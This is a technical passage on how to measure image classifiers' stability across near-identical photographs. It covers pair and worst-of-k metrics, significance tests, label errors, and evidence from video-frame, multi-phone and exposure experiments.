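Even when one image in a pair is an edited version of the other, changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total score. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, asked a small vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, multiple-choice questions about pictures before and after shifting them. The shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so 1,312 changes lowered the number of right answers by only 76. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated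 portraits* (2026), two models' overall scores barely moved when the researchers swapped the example pictures shown before the test, although 29% of one model's answers on individual portraits and 32% of the other's flipped.

The accuracy difference becomes informative when the order of the photographs in each pair has a meaning. If *x* is always the daylight photograph and *x*′ the one taken at dusk, *h* − *r* measures how much less accurate the model is on the dusk photographs.

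### Agreement that accuracy alone would produce

A model with 99% accuracy on each side cannot disagree with itself on more than 2% of pairs, whereas a model with 60% accuracy can do so on up to 80%. Part of any gap in disagreement between two models may therefore come from accuracy alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with the same problem when they compared the errors of people and neural networks on the same pictures. Their correction also works for one model on two pictures. If errors on the two sides were independent, a model with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ would be right on both or wrong on both in a share

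*c* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

of pairs. For 91% on each side this is 83.6%, and the model in the example manages 88%. Cohen's kappa expresses the excess as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (0.880 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when accuracies are equal, a kappa of 0.27 means the results look as if the second outcome copied the first in 27% of pairs and was independent of it in the rest. They also warn that kappa is unstable near perfect accuracy, where it depends on a handful of errors, and undefined when there are none. Kappa is a useful supplement to the raw counts but can't replace them, because the 12% is what a user experiences.

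### Sets of more than two photographs

For a famous fountain, a photo-sharing site may offer 20 similar pictures instead of two. Worst-of-*k* accuracy extends the strict rule to such sets. For *N* sets of *k* photographs, where *x*ᵢⱼ is photograph *j* of set *i*,

worst-of-*k* accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Πⱼ **1**[*f*(*x*ᵢⱼ) = *y*ᵢ].

The product is 1 only if every answer in the set is right. The pm-*k* score of Shankar and colleagues applies this rule to the frames up to *k* places before or after an anchor, so pm-10 covers about 20 neighbours.

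Adding photographs to a set can only lower the score. If a model fails on each picture independently 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure among 20 is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%.

The same model would have a worst-of-two accuracy of 98.0% and a worst-of-20 accuracy of 81.8%. Scores with different *k* are not comparable, because the difference would look like a large loss of robustness where there is none.

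Real failures are not independent, because the photographs in a set share an object, a background and often the light. The model may misclassify a rare breed of dog in all 20 photographs of a set. In 1,000 sets of 20, the same 1% failure rate means 200 failures. If these fill ten sets completely, only 1% of sets contain a failure, but if each falls in a different set, 20% do. Shankar and colleagues use two videos to show that pm-*k* scores can differ greatly even when accuracy per frame is the same.

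Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured both an average and a worst case by shifting the frame of ImageNet pictures by a few pixels. As the shift size rose from one pixel to nine, the share of random shifts that left ResNet-50's label unchanged fell from 94.5% to 91.6%, and the share of pictures that kept the same label under every allowed shift fell from 86.5% to 69.8%. If each shift failed independently 8.4% of the time, about 42% of pictures would keep their label through just ten shifts, so the failures evidently cluster in certain pictures.

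With computed changes a tester can raise *k* at will, and *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) describes how this moves the test from a single random choice towards an exhaustive search. On a photo-sharing site, the number of photographs in a set depends on how popular the subject is. A worst-case score over whole sets would therefore be harsher on the Eiffel Tower than on a village church. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formula for repeated attempts at a task that solves this problem. If the model is right on *c* of the *n* photographs in a set, the share of possible groups of *k* in which it is right every time is

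C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With four right answers out of five and *k* = 2, this is 6/10, or 60%. Averaging over sets puts large and small ones on the same scale.

The formula treats all photographs in a set as interchangeable. This is wrong if reviewers compared each photograph only with an anchor, because two non-anchor photographs may not resemble each other. The tester can then keep the anchor in every group and choose the other *k* − 1 photographs from the rest of the set.

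### Sampling error and the comparison of two models

With *N* independent pairs, the 95% margin of error for a disagreement rate *d* is about

1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*N*).

With a measured rate of 12% on 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is 2.0 percentage points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 10% and 14%. Halving the margin requires 4,000 pairs.

Pairs from one photographer or one landmark are not independent, which widens the margin. If each photographer contributed ten pairs and the correlation between outcomes within a photographer were 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and the margin would grow to about 2.8 points. A tester who doesn't know the correlation can use the bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the data. Each resample should draw photographers, with all their pairs, instead of single pairs.

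Two models tested on the same pairs call for a paired test. Score each pair as a pass if the model gets both photographs right. McNemar's test ignores the pairs that both models pass or both fail and looks at the rest. If *n*₁ pairs go to the first model alone and *n*₂ to the second alone, the statistic is

χ² = (|*n*₁ − *n*₂| − 1)² / (*n*₁ + *n*₂),

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses this form and switches to an exact binomial calculation when the two counts add up to fewer than 25.

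Suppose a second model has a worst-of-two accuracy of 87%, against 85% for the first. If the second passes 60 pairs that the first fails, and the first passes 40 that the second fails, χ² is 3.61 and the gap just misses statistical significance. If the counts are 30 and 10, the gap is still two points, but χ² is 9.03 and chance is an unlikely explanation.

The same counts determine how many pairs a test needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula

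*N*\* = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²,

where δ is the gap between the models and σ² is the variance of the difference in their scores on a pair. It gives the number of pairs needed to detect the gap 80% of the time. For a two-point gap, the answer is about 1,950 pairs if the models differ on 10% of them and about 780 if they differ on 4%. A thousand pairs are thus enough for a rough disagreement rate, but often too few to rank two good models. Pairing does help. In 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that it reduced the required number of test items by a median factor of 2.15 compared with a formula for separate samples. Clustering works in the other direction. On one language benchmark, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small to resolve, and six were once Kotawala allowed for questions on the same subject being related.

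Applying McNemar's test to *h* and *r* within one model would be a mistake. It tests whether the first photographs were harder than the second ones, but a coin toss decided which photograph came first, so any such difference is due to chance.

An ordinary classifier returns the same label for the same file, but many vision-language models choose their output partly at random, so their labels can change between runs. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports five identical runs of one such model on the same clips, with accuracies spanning seven points. A tester should submit each photograph to such a model twice. If the labels disagree on 5% of identical repeats and 12% of real pairs, the differences between the photographs cannot explain the full 12%.

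### Wrong and incomplete labels

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation pictures and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the pictures had several valid labels. Wrong labels and multiple valid labels affect pair scores differently.

A wrong label shared by both photographs mostly lowers accuracy. Suppose that 20 of the 30 pairs where the model got both photographs wrong were mislabeled, and that its answers were actually right. Correcting the labels raises accuracy from 91% to 93% and worst-of-two accuracy from 85% to 87%. Conditional accuracy hardly changes, and disagreement stays at 12%. The assumption that wrong labels are concentrated in such pairs is realistic. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the corrected labels to examine the pictures that 66 classifiers all got wrong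 and found that 61% were mislabeled, compared with 11% of all pictures. The share also rose as Guo required a single classifier to fail on more views of the same picture.

Wrong labels can also hide a change in correctness or create a false one. If the true label is "wolf" but the dataset has "husky", a model that answers "wolf" and then "fox" goes from right to wrong but is scored as wrong both times. A model that answers "fox" and then "husky" is wrong both times but is scored as unstable.

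Incomplete labels inflate the disagreement rate more directly. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard and a mouse. If only "mouse" counts, a model that answers "mouse" for one shot and "keyboard" for the next appears to fail, though both answers are true. Accepting any valid label fixes this. Labelling the two photographs separately is riskier still. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports groups of duplicate images in which every copy had a different label, so a model that gave every copy the same answer would be marked right on at most one.

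Label errors affect models' rankings less than their scores. When Guo corrected the labels in part of a benchmark built from pictures that classifiers had got wrong, the best model gained between 1 and 8 points, depending on whether the old label still counted as correct. When it did not count, no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

### Stable answers that are wrong

A useless program that answers "dog" for every picture has a disagreement rate of zero. Its conditional accuracy is 100%, because whenever it is right on the first photograph, the second also shows a dog. Both accuracy and worst-of-two accuracy show the problem, since the worst-of-two score equals the share of pairs that show dogs. Reports that give conditional accuracy or disagreement should therefore always include accuracy too.

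Real models can come close to this. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked medical models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in several wordings. On one dataset, one model changed its answer between wordings for only 1.5% of the questions. For the other 98.5%, its answer stayed the same across wordings and when the researchers removed the X-ray. It was still right 82.6% of the time, since 81% of the correct answers were "yes", so even its accuracy did little to reveal the problem. A comparable check for photographs would be to cover the dog and see whether the model still answers "dog" from the lawn and the bench.

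### Worst-case or average scoring

Researchers disagree about whether a robustness score should count the worst answer in a set or the average one, and the two can differ widely. In tests by Wani and colleagues, which used edits such as shifts, rotations and added text, 7.9% of all edits changed the model's answer, but 37.6% of pictures had at least one edit that did.

The argument for scoring by the worst case is that a single failure matters in some uses. A car that recognises a pedestrian in 19 frames and misses the twentieth may brake too late, and Shankar and colleagues justify their strict metric by the need for reliable predictions on every frame. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found such failures with a few random rotations and shifts, without a determined attacker, and concluded that they matter outside security too.

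Those who prefer averages, including *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022), object that a single odd case can dominate a score that depends on the nearest failure. This objection is especially strong for photographs from a sharing site, because the chance that a set contains an unsuitable photograph grows with *k*, just as the chance of a model error does. If reviewers wrongly admit 1% of photographs, independently of each other, 18.2% of sets of 20 contain an unsuitable one. An average also measures what most users want to know. Someone who photographs a plant once to learn its name wants to know how often the answer is wrong, not whether some other angle would have failed. But averages also depend on the sample, as *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out, and a collection with many easy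 bursts will make any model look stable.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes training models to withstand most changes to their input instead of all of them. The equivalent score would be the share of sets in which the model classifies at least, say, 18 of 20 photographs correctly. This tolerates an occasional bad picture, although the cut-off is arbitrary.

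The right score depends on how the answers are used. If a single error triggers an action with serious consequences, use of the worst case is appropriate, with *k* set to the number of pictures the system will receive. If a system takes a majority vote over several shots, even the average understates its accuracy. For plain pairs the choice matters little in practice, because average accuracy and worst-of-two accuracy differ by exactly half the disagreement rate, which is six points in the example.

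## Evidence from neighbouring video frames

A typical video camera takes 25 to 30 pictures a second, so nearly every frame has unedited near-duplicates. In 2019 two groups built on smaller demonstrations and ran large tests of classifiers on neighbouring video frames.

### A fox, an otter and a one-pixel shift

*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) shows two neighbouring video frames of a fox that look the same to a person. A leading classifier of the time gave "fox" a score of 27% on one frame and 63% on the other, so a program that accepts only scores above 50% would recognise the fox in only one of them.

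Their remedy, stability training, adds a term to the quantity that training minimises. For each training picture *x*, a program makes a noisy copy *x*′, and the total becomes

*L*₀(*x*) + α *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)).

*L*₀ is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the clean picture, *D* measures how far apart the network's outputs for the two versions are, and α sets how much this distance counts. *L*₀ leaves out the noisy copy because training on noisy pictures as ordinary examples had made the network worse on an image-ranking task. On ImageNet pictures with very heavy JPEG compression, stability training raised accuracy from 61.1% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the originals stayed at about 78%. Zheng and colleagues measured the benefit only on edited copies, so it is unclear whether the method would have helped with the fox.

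Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, showed a similar failure with an otter, where a very small change in posture sharply lowered the score for the correct class. They also found that shifting an image by a single pixel changed a network's label nearly 30% of the time in some procedures that shrank each picture and placed it in a larger frame. With ordinary crops, the label changed 6% of the time for one version of ResNet-50 and 14% for another.

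They traced much of the problem to a step that saves computing. At several stages, a network keeps its responses only at regularly spaced positions, such as every second one, and discards the rest. If part of the network responds only when an otter's ear is exactly in the centre of its view, a one-pixel shift can move that response from a kept position to a discarded one. In one of the networks they tested, these stages together reduce the number of positions by a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact stability holds for only one shift in 60², or 3,600. An animal walking across a video shifts in the same way, so this mechanism probably causes some of the flicker between frames.

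### The average loss on YouTube frames

Gu and colleagues moved from selected examples to a large sample drawn from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of 380,000 video segments, each 15 to 20 seconds long and chosen to show an object in a natural setting. They took 56,209 anchor frames from separate shots, along with the five frames before and five after each anchor at 15 frames per second, or a third of a second on either side.

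Ready-made ImageNet classifiers were 27% less accurate on these frames on average. The group therefore trained 12 architectures on anchor frames, both from scratch and starting from networks already trained on ImageNet. The models trained from scratch reached accuracies between 72.5% and 80.4%, and the others between 83.9% and 88.7%. Conditional accuracy, the score used, fell as the frames moved further apart in time. According to Shankar and colleagues, the best models lost about 3% on frames up to 0.3 seconds away.

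More accurate models were also more robust. This is partly automatic, because conditional accuracy tends to rise with accuracy even when a model's predictions are not especially stable.

Gu and colleagues then checked which computed changes predict robustness on video. Across the 24 models, robustness between frames had a correlation of 0.97 with robustness to small image shifts, 0.96 with robustness to changes in colour saturation and 0.95 with robustness to changes in hue. The correlation was much weaker for Gaussian noise (0.65), Gaussian blur (0.50) and JPEG compression (0.40), and slightly negative for pixelation. They concluded that shifts and colour changes are good substitutes when no suitable video is available. However, the 24 models form two groups, and every model in one group is more accurate than every model in the other. Any measure that improves with accuracy will separate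 the groups and produce a high correlation, so the correlation for shifts would probably be lower among models of similar accuracy.

In the same data, these failures bear little resemblance to adversarial examples. An attacker can usually change each pixel value by at most about 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Between video frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change in a pixel value averaged 213, because a slight shift in a dark edge can turn a bright pixel dark. Of the pairs in which a model classified the anchor frame correctly and its neighbour incorrectly, fewer than 0.01% stayed within the attacker's limit.

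The group also tried 25 settings for each of six training techniques, including label smoothing, weight decay (which penalises large model weights) and a form of adversarial training. No technique helped every architecture. The reported gains for individual architectures were between 0.8 and 1.3 points.

### The worst frame near each anchor

Shankar and colleagues used a stricter score on fewer videos. Their two test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, contain 1,109 and 2,030 anchors with neighbours that four experts approved, for a total of 57,897 images. YTBB-Robust draws on the same YouTube collection as the test by Gu and colleagues and shares some of its anchors. They compared each model's accuracy on the anchors with its pm-10 accuracy, the worst-case score over the approved neighbours.

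The 2019 version of the paper covers 45 classifiers and gives median drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. The second figure does not match the paper's full results, which list 60 classifiers for YTBB-Robust with a median drop of about 15 points. Only two of the 60 dropped by less than 10 points. The listed drops on ImageNet-Vid-Robust have a median of 17, so the typical loss was similar on both sets.

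The table shows accuracy in percent on the anchors and on the worst frames, and the difference in percentage points. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers continued training an already trained network on frames from the matching video collection.

| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 67.5 → 52.5 (15.0) | 57.0 → 43.8 (13.2) |
| ResNet-50, also trained on JPEG-compressed pictures | 68.8 → 53.2 (15.6) | 62.3 → 45.7 (16.6) |
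| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3 → 40.8 (13.5) | 53.6 → 43.2 (10.4) |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video | 80.8 → 65.7 (15.1) | 91.4 → 82.0 (9.4) |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 84.8 → 70.2 (14.6) | 92.9 → 84.7 (8.2) |

Each accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust has a margin of error of about two to three points, so small differences between the drops mean little.

Training on pictures with added noise, blur or compression did not reduce the drop in accuracy. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on many video frames of moving animals and vehicles raised its accuracy by 13 points on one set and 34 on the other, but the drop stayed the same on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and shrank by about four points on YTBB-Robust. The fine-tuned network still often misclassified at least one frame out of about 20.

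The losses were spread across many kinds of object. For the fine-tuned ResNet-152, the median drop per class on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was 14.0 points, close to the overall drop, although lions and monkeys were especially hard. The models also shared some failures. When all of them were tested on the same frame from each set, the one that most models got wrong, accuracy still fell substantially, though less than when each model was tested on its own worst frame.

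Adversarial training has more mixed results. The adversarially trained model in the table loses less accuracy than ResNet-50, but it is much less accurate to begin with and remains less accurate on the worst frames. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet models on the two sets and worked out how accurate a standard model with the same anchor accuracy would be on the worst frames. Adversarially trained models were more accurate than this by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But the ResNet-50 models among them were less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, by 8.5 and 0.7 points respectively. Their advantage over standard models with the same anchor accuracy is therefore of little use to someone who could run an ordinary ResNet-50 instead.

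The version that Shankar and colleagues published in 2021 covers 47 classifiers and adds a worst-case training procedure, which finds the neighbour with the largest error for each training frame and trains the network on it. The drop in accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust fell from 15.1 points to 6.4, which the group considers promising. But anchor accuracy was only 36.2%, and worst-frame accuracy was 29.8%. Worst-frame accuracy was therefore 82% of anchor accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50, so nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from the lower anchor accuracy.

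Object detectors had the same problem. They were scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds and names objects with few false alarms. On the worst frames, one detector's score fell from 62.8 to 48.8, and two others lost 12.5 and 15.7 points. When the group ignored the names and scored only whether the boxes were in the right place, the three detectors still lost between 10.6 and 12.4 points, so changes between frames make detectors worse at locating objects as well as naming them.

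### A loss of 3% and a loss of 16 points

The two tests look about equally far to either side of the anchor, yet one gives a loss of about 3% and the other a median of 16 points. Most of the difference comes from the score. Conditional accuracy measures how often a neighbouring frame fails, while pm-10 measures how often at least one of about 20 does. If each neighbour failed independently 3% of the time, the share of sets with at least one failure would be

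1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

If failures always filled whole sets, the share would be only 3%, and real failures lie between these extremes.

The models also differ in their training data. Gu and colleagues trained theirs on frames from the YouTube collection, while most of the classifiers behind the 16-point loss were trained only on ImageNet. The 3% is therefore best compared with the 8 to 9 points that the fine-tuned ResNets lost on YTBB-Robust. This comparison removes roughly half of the gap, and the number of frames used to calculate each score can plausibly explain the rest.

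Human review cannot explain why Gu and colleagues found a smaller loss than Shankar and colleagues. Gu and colleagues had nobody check their frames, and checking lowers the measured loss, as it did for Shankar and colleagues. With the same checks, the loss in the earlier test would probably have been below 3%. Review matters more for deciding whether such a small loss is real. Shankar and colleagues object that, without review, fast movement of the camera or the object could account for the whole 3%, though it could not account for a 15-point drop that remained after four people had approved the frames.

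### Compression, blur and a shared camera

Video compression could make similar frames look different to a classifier. A compressed video file stores only some frames, called i-frames, as complete pictures. The decoder rebuilds p-frames from earlier frames and a record of what changed, and b-frames from both earlier and later frames. The rebuilt frames can contain small errors, and a score based on the worst frame might mostly reflect these errors.

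Shankar and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. If compression errors were the cause, training on pictures with similar damage should help, and the JPEG row in the table shows that it did not. They also removed one type of frame at a time and tested the fine-tuned ResNet-152 again:

| Frames in the test | Anchors | Anchor accuracy | Worst-frame accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,109 | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 |
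| Without i-frames | 1,104 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 14.4 |
| Without p-frames | 415 | 83.9 | 73.7 | 10.2 |
| Without b-frames | 699 | 85.4 | 73.2 | 12.2 |

They call these differences modest and conclude that compression isn't a significant cause. That is mostly convincing, since a drop of at least 10 points remains in every row. But removing p-frames shrinks the drop from 14.6 to 10.2 points, almost a third, and the test can't show why. Removing frames leaves fewer neighbours per anchor, which by itself makes a worst-case score milder, and the 415 remaining anchors come from different videos than the other 694. The remaining frames are also compressed, so the test compares kinds of compression rather than compressed and uncompressed pictures. A fairer check would remove the same number of frames at random.

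Frame rate made little difference. For videos at 25, 29 and 30 frames per second, the drops were 14.0, 12.8 and 16.6 points. Motion blur is harder to rule out. The reviewers rejected pairs with a significant change in blur, but a change too slight for them to notice may still affect a network.

A larger limitation is that both frames come from one camera, less than half a second apart. The light, lens and image processing are nearly constant, and the viewpoint usually moves very little. Video therefore tests only the smallest of the changes in time and viewpoint that the 2019 proposal mentions, and it does not test a change of camera. The drop of about 15 points can't be assumed to apply to photographs from a sharing site. It could be considerably larger for photographs taken by two tourists with different phones at the same fountain. It could also be smaller, because people tend to post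 sharp, well-framed photographs, whereas a random video frame may show its subject partly hidden.

### CLIP and self-supervised models

Researchers have also used the two test sets with several kinds of model newer than the classifiers in these tables. The largest change came with CLIP, a model that learned to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. It can sort pictures into any list of named classes without training on labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, gives its results on both sets and compares them with those of Noisy Student, a large network trained with 300 million extra pictures.

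| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 95.3 → 89.2 (6.1) | 95.2 → 88.5 (6.7) |
| CLIP, final layer trained on ImageNet | 89.1 → 77.2 (11.9) | 68.7 → 63.1 (5.6) |
| Noisy Student | 88.0 → 82.1 (5.9) | 67.7 → 63.5 (4.2) |

Shankar and colleagues added CLIP to the 2021 version of their paper and describe it as significantly more accurate and more robust than any other model they tested. They did not test Noisy Student, whose accuracy drops slightly less than CLIP's.

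Much of CLIP's lead in accuracy comes from the labels it can use. The video sets use broad classes such as "person", and zero-shot CLIP can use these names directly. An ImageNet classifier can output only ImageNet's 1,000 narrower classes. Researchers therefore have to count "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as correct labels for a person, and most people fit none of the three. When CLIP's final layer was trained on ImageNet's classes, its anchor accuracy on YTBB-Robust was 26.5 points lower, about the same as Noisy Student's.

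The labels may also affect stability, since the drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was almost twice as large with ImageNet's classes. But using a few broad classes is not enough to make a network stable. When Shankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on only the 30 classes of that set, its accuracy still fell from 61.0% on the anchors to 44.9% on the worst frames.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared CLIP with ImageNet-trained models of the same architecture. They report the average of anchor and worst-frame accuracy, so their figures do not show the drop between the two. With ResNet-50, CLIP scored 4.8 points higher on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 6.6 points higher on YTBB-Robust. With the newer vision transformer ViT-B/16, it scored 1.5 and 0.7 points lower. CLIP's type of training therefore does not guarantee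 better results on video frames, and some of the progress since 2019 probably comes from better architectures.

Other researchers tried to make networks more stable by training them on unlabelled video. Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, took two frames from the same 2.56-second clip and trained a network, VITO, to produce similar outputs for both. This is close to training on the changes that the test measures. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, VITO's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 57.2%, a drop of 13.4 points, while a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet pictures fell from 67.7% to 52.4%, a drop of 15.3. DINO, which learns only from unlabelled still pictures, dropped 13.2 points, so VITO's main gain was in accuracy.

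Earlier methods that learned from video did worse in the same comparison. Two of them, VIVI and CycleCon, lost 21.4 and 20.3 points, more than the ordinary ResNet-50. *Self-Supervised Learning of Video-Induced Visual Invariances* (2019), which introduced VIVI, also tested a version trained on both labelled ImageNet pictures and video. That version was slightly more robust than a network trained on the labelled pictures alone, but the difference was within the margin of error. *Representation learning from videos in-the-wild* (2020) extended this approach from whole frames to the objects in them, and reported better accuracy than its baseline on both video sets. Parthasarathy and colleagues attribute part of VITO's success to their choice of videos, which they matched to ImageNet's categories.

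Tests with shifted pictures give indirect evidence about two newer models. In the test by Gu and colleagues, robustness to shifts was the best predictor of robustness on video. Shifman and Weiss tested both models with one-pixel shifts, which imitate a very slight turn of the camera. A random shift left the label unchanged 97.6% of the time for DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and 94.4% for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion pictures. OpenCLIP was no steadier than ResNet-50, a network from 2015. At least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed OpenCLIP's label for 14.6% of pictures and DINOv2's for 6.6%. The link to video is uncertain, because Gu and colleagues measured it on older networks with a different design. If it holds for these models, a much larger training set did not by itself make OpenCLIP steadier on video than ResNet-50.

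## Evidence from photographing the same object again under control

Several groups have tested changes that neighbouring video frames can't show, such as using a different phone or switching on a lamp. They worked in darkened rooms, kept the object still and changed one thing at a time. If a classifier's answer then differs, that factor is the likely cause, a conclusion that pairs from a photo-sharing site rarely allow.

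Even in a darkened room, no two shots are identical, because every sensor adds some random noise. Cidon and colleagues photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart, with a Samsung phone that nobody touched between shots. A classifier labelled one photograph "water bottle" and the other "bubble". Before attributing a change like this to a new phone, a tester has to know how often it also happens between shots on the old one.

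### Five phones in front of one screen

For their main experiment, Cidon and colleagues put five phones on a mount in front of a computer screen and darkened the room with curtains. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app triggered each phone when a new picture appeared. The researchers repeated this from five angles and collected 68,125 photographs. They classified all the photographs with MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, and checked the answers by hand.

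Accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the network was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on another's. This instability rate is higher than the rate for two phones, because five photographs give more chances for the results to differ. If the network is right on one phone and wrong on the other four, or the reverse, the results differ for 4 of the 10 possible pairs of phones. If the phones split two against three, they differ for 6 of the 10. For two randomly chosen phones, the network would therefore be right on one and wrong on the other for about 6% to 10% of the pictures.

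The group then looked for the cause. They tested compression and image processing by converting each raw file in several ways. Raw files hold the sensor's data before most of the phone's processing. They tested the processor and operating system by running the network on five phones with the same stored pictures. The last column shows their results converted to disagreement between two randomly chosen versions.

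| What differed | Versions | Instability | Disagreement per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 5 | 14–17% | 6–10% |
| JPEG quality | 3 | 7.6% | 5% |
| File format | 4 | 9.7% | 5–6% |
| Program that converted the raw file | 2 | 14.1% | 14% |
| Processor and operating system | 5 | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The small effect in the last row of the table came from the way phones decode JPEG files, and it vanished when Cidon and colleagues used PNG files instead. They conclude that compression and image processing explain most of the instability between phones. The table gives some reason to doubt this. They could not access the phones' own processing, so they compared Adobe Photoshop with ImageMagick, a free conversion program, and results differed more often between these programs than between two typical phones. Accuracy also differed, at 50.0% and 54.8%. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the effect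 of the phones' processing. It also uses edited copies of one exposure, not separate shots.

In a further experiment, the group converted raw files from the iPhone and the Samsung phone with the same program, which should have removed most differences in processing and compression. Instability between the two phones fell by only 11.5% of its previous value. The researchers suspect that the phones had already processed the supposedly raw files. The remaining instability could also come from the lenses, the sensors, noise or small differences in the phones' positions. The group left the study of cameras and lenses to future work, so the experiment shows that changing phones matters but does not identify which part of the phone is responsible.

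Most of the unstable pictures were borderline cases, in which the network gave low scores to both its right and wrong answers. For a smaller group, its confidence was very high on one phone's photograph and low on the other's.

Cidon and colleagues also tried the stability training of Zheng and colleagues, this time on photographs from real cameras. After ordinary further training on Samsung photographs, instability between the Samsung phone and the iPhone was about 7%. When they also trained the network to produce similar internal outputs for the matching iPhone photographs, instability fell to 3.9%. With ten iPhone photographs per class, it fell to 4.2%. With computed changes in colour, contrast and compression instead of iPhone photographs, it fell to 4.5%. The paper's headline figure is a 75% reduction, but much of that comes from the ordinary further training. Counting an answer as correct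 if the right label was among the network's top three reduced instability by about 30%, but this helps only if a user can pick from a list.

### Exposure and light on screens and prints

Three camera settings control how bright a photograph is. Shutter speed determines how long light reaches the sensor, aperture is the size of the lens opening, and ISO determines how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. A slow shutter also blurs movement, a wide aperture keeps less of the scene in focus, and a high ISO adds noise.

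Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, varied these settings to build ImageNet-ES. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one with the room's lamps on and off. Under each lighting condition, they took five shots of every picture with automatic exposure. They also took 64 shots with manual settings of each picture in one half of the set and 27 of each picture in the other half, for a total of 202,000 photographs.

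A screen gives off its own light, which limits the effect of the lamps. For *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and photographed them under six combinations of lamp brightness and direction. This collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the 12 models in the 2025 paper. "Manual" is the average over all 27 manual settings.

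| Model | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual | Print, automatic | Print, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50, more data and computed distortions | 87.0 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 23.6 |
| OpenCLIP, large version | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |

ResNet-50 lost more than half of its accuracy with automatic exposure. The newer models lost much less on the screen but still lost at least 30 points on the prints. On the screen, ResNet-50 did worse with automatic exposure than with a random manual setting. The 2024 paper's explanation is that automatic exposure produces images that please people, which don't necessarily suit a model. However, a bright screen in a dark room is also a difficult scene for a light meter, and on the prints every model did better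 with automatic exposure than with manual settings on average. The result on the screen may therefore be due more to the studio conditions than to automatic exposure in general.

Changing only the lamps had a smaller effect on average accuracy. With automatic exposure, switching them on or off changed four models' accuracy on the screen by 2.4 to 4.4 points. With some fixed manual settings, the gap reached 18.2 points because the camera could no longer compensate. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the prints for each of the six lighting conditions, with one version of CLIP scoring between 34.9% and 39.4% under automatic exposure. These differences in accuracy give only a minimum for the number of changed answers.

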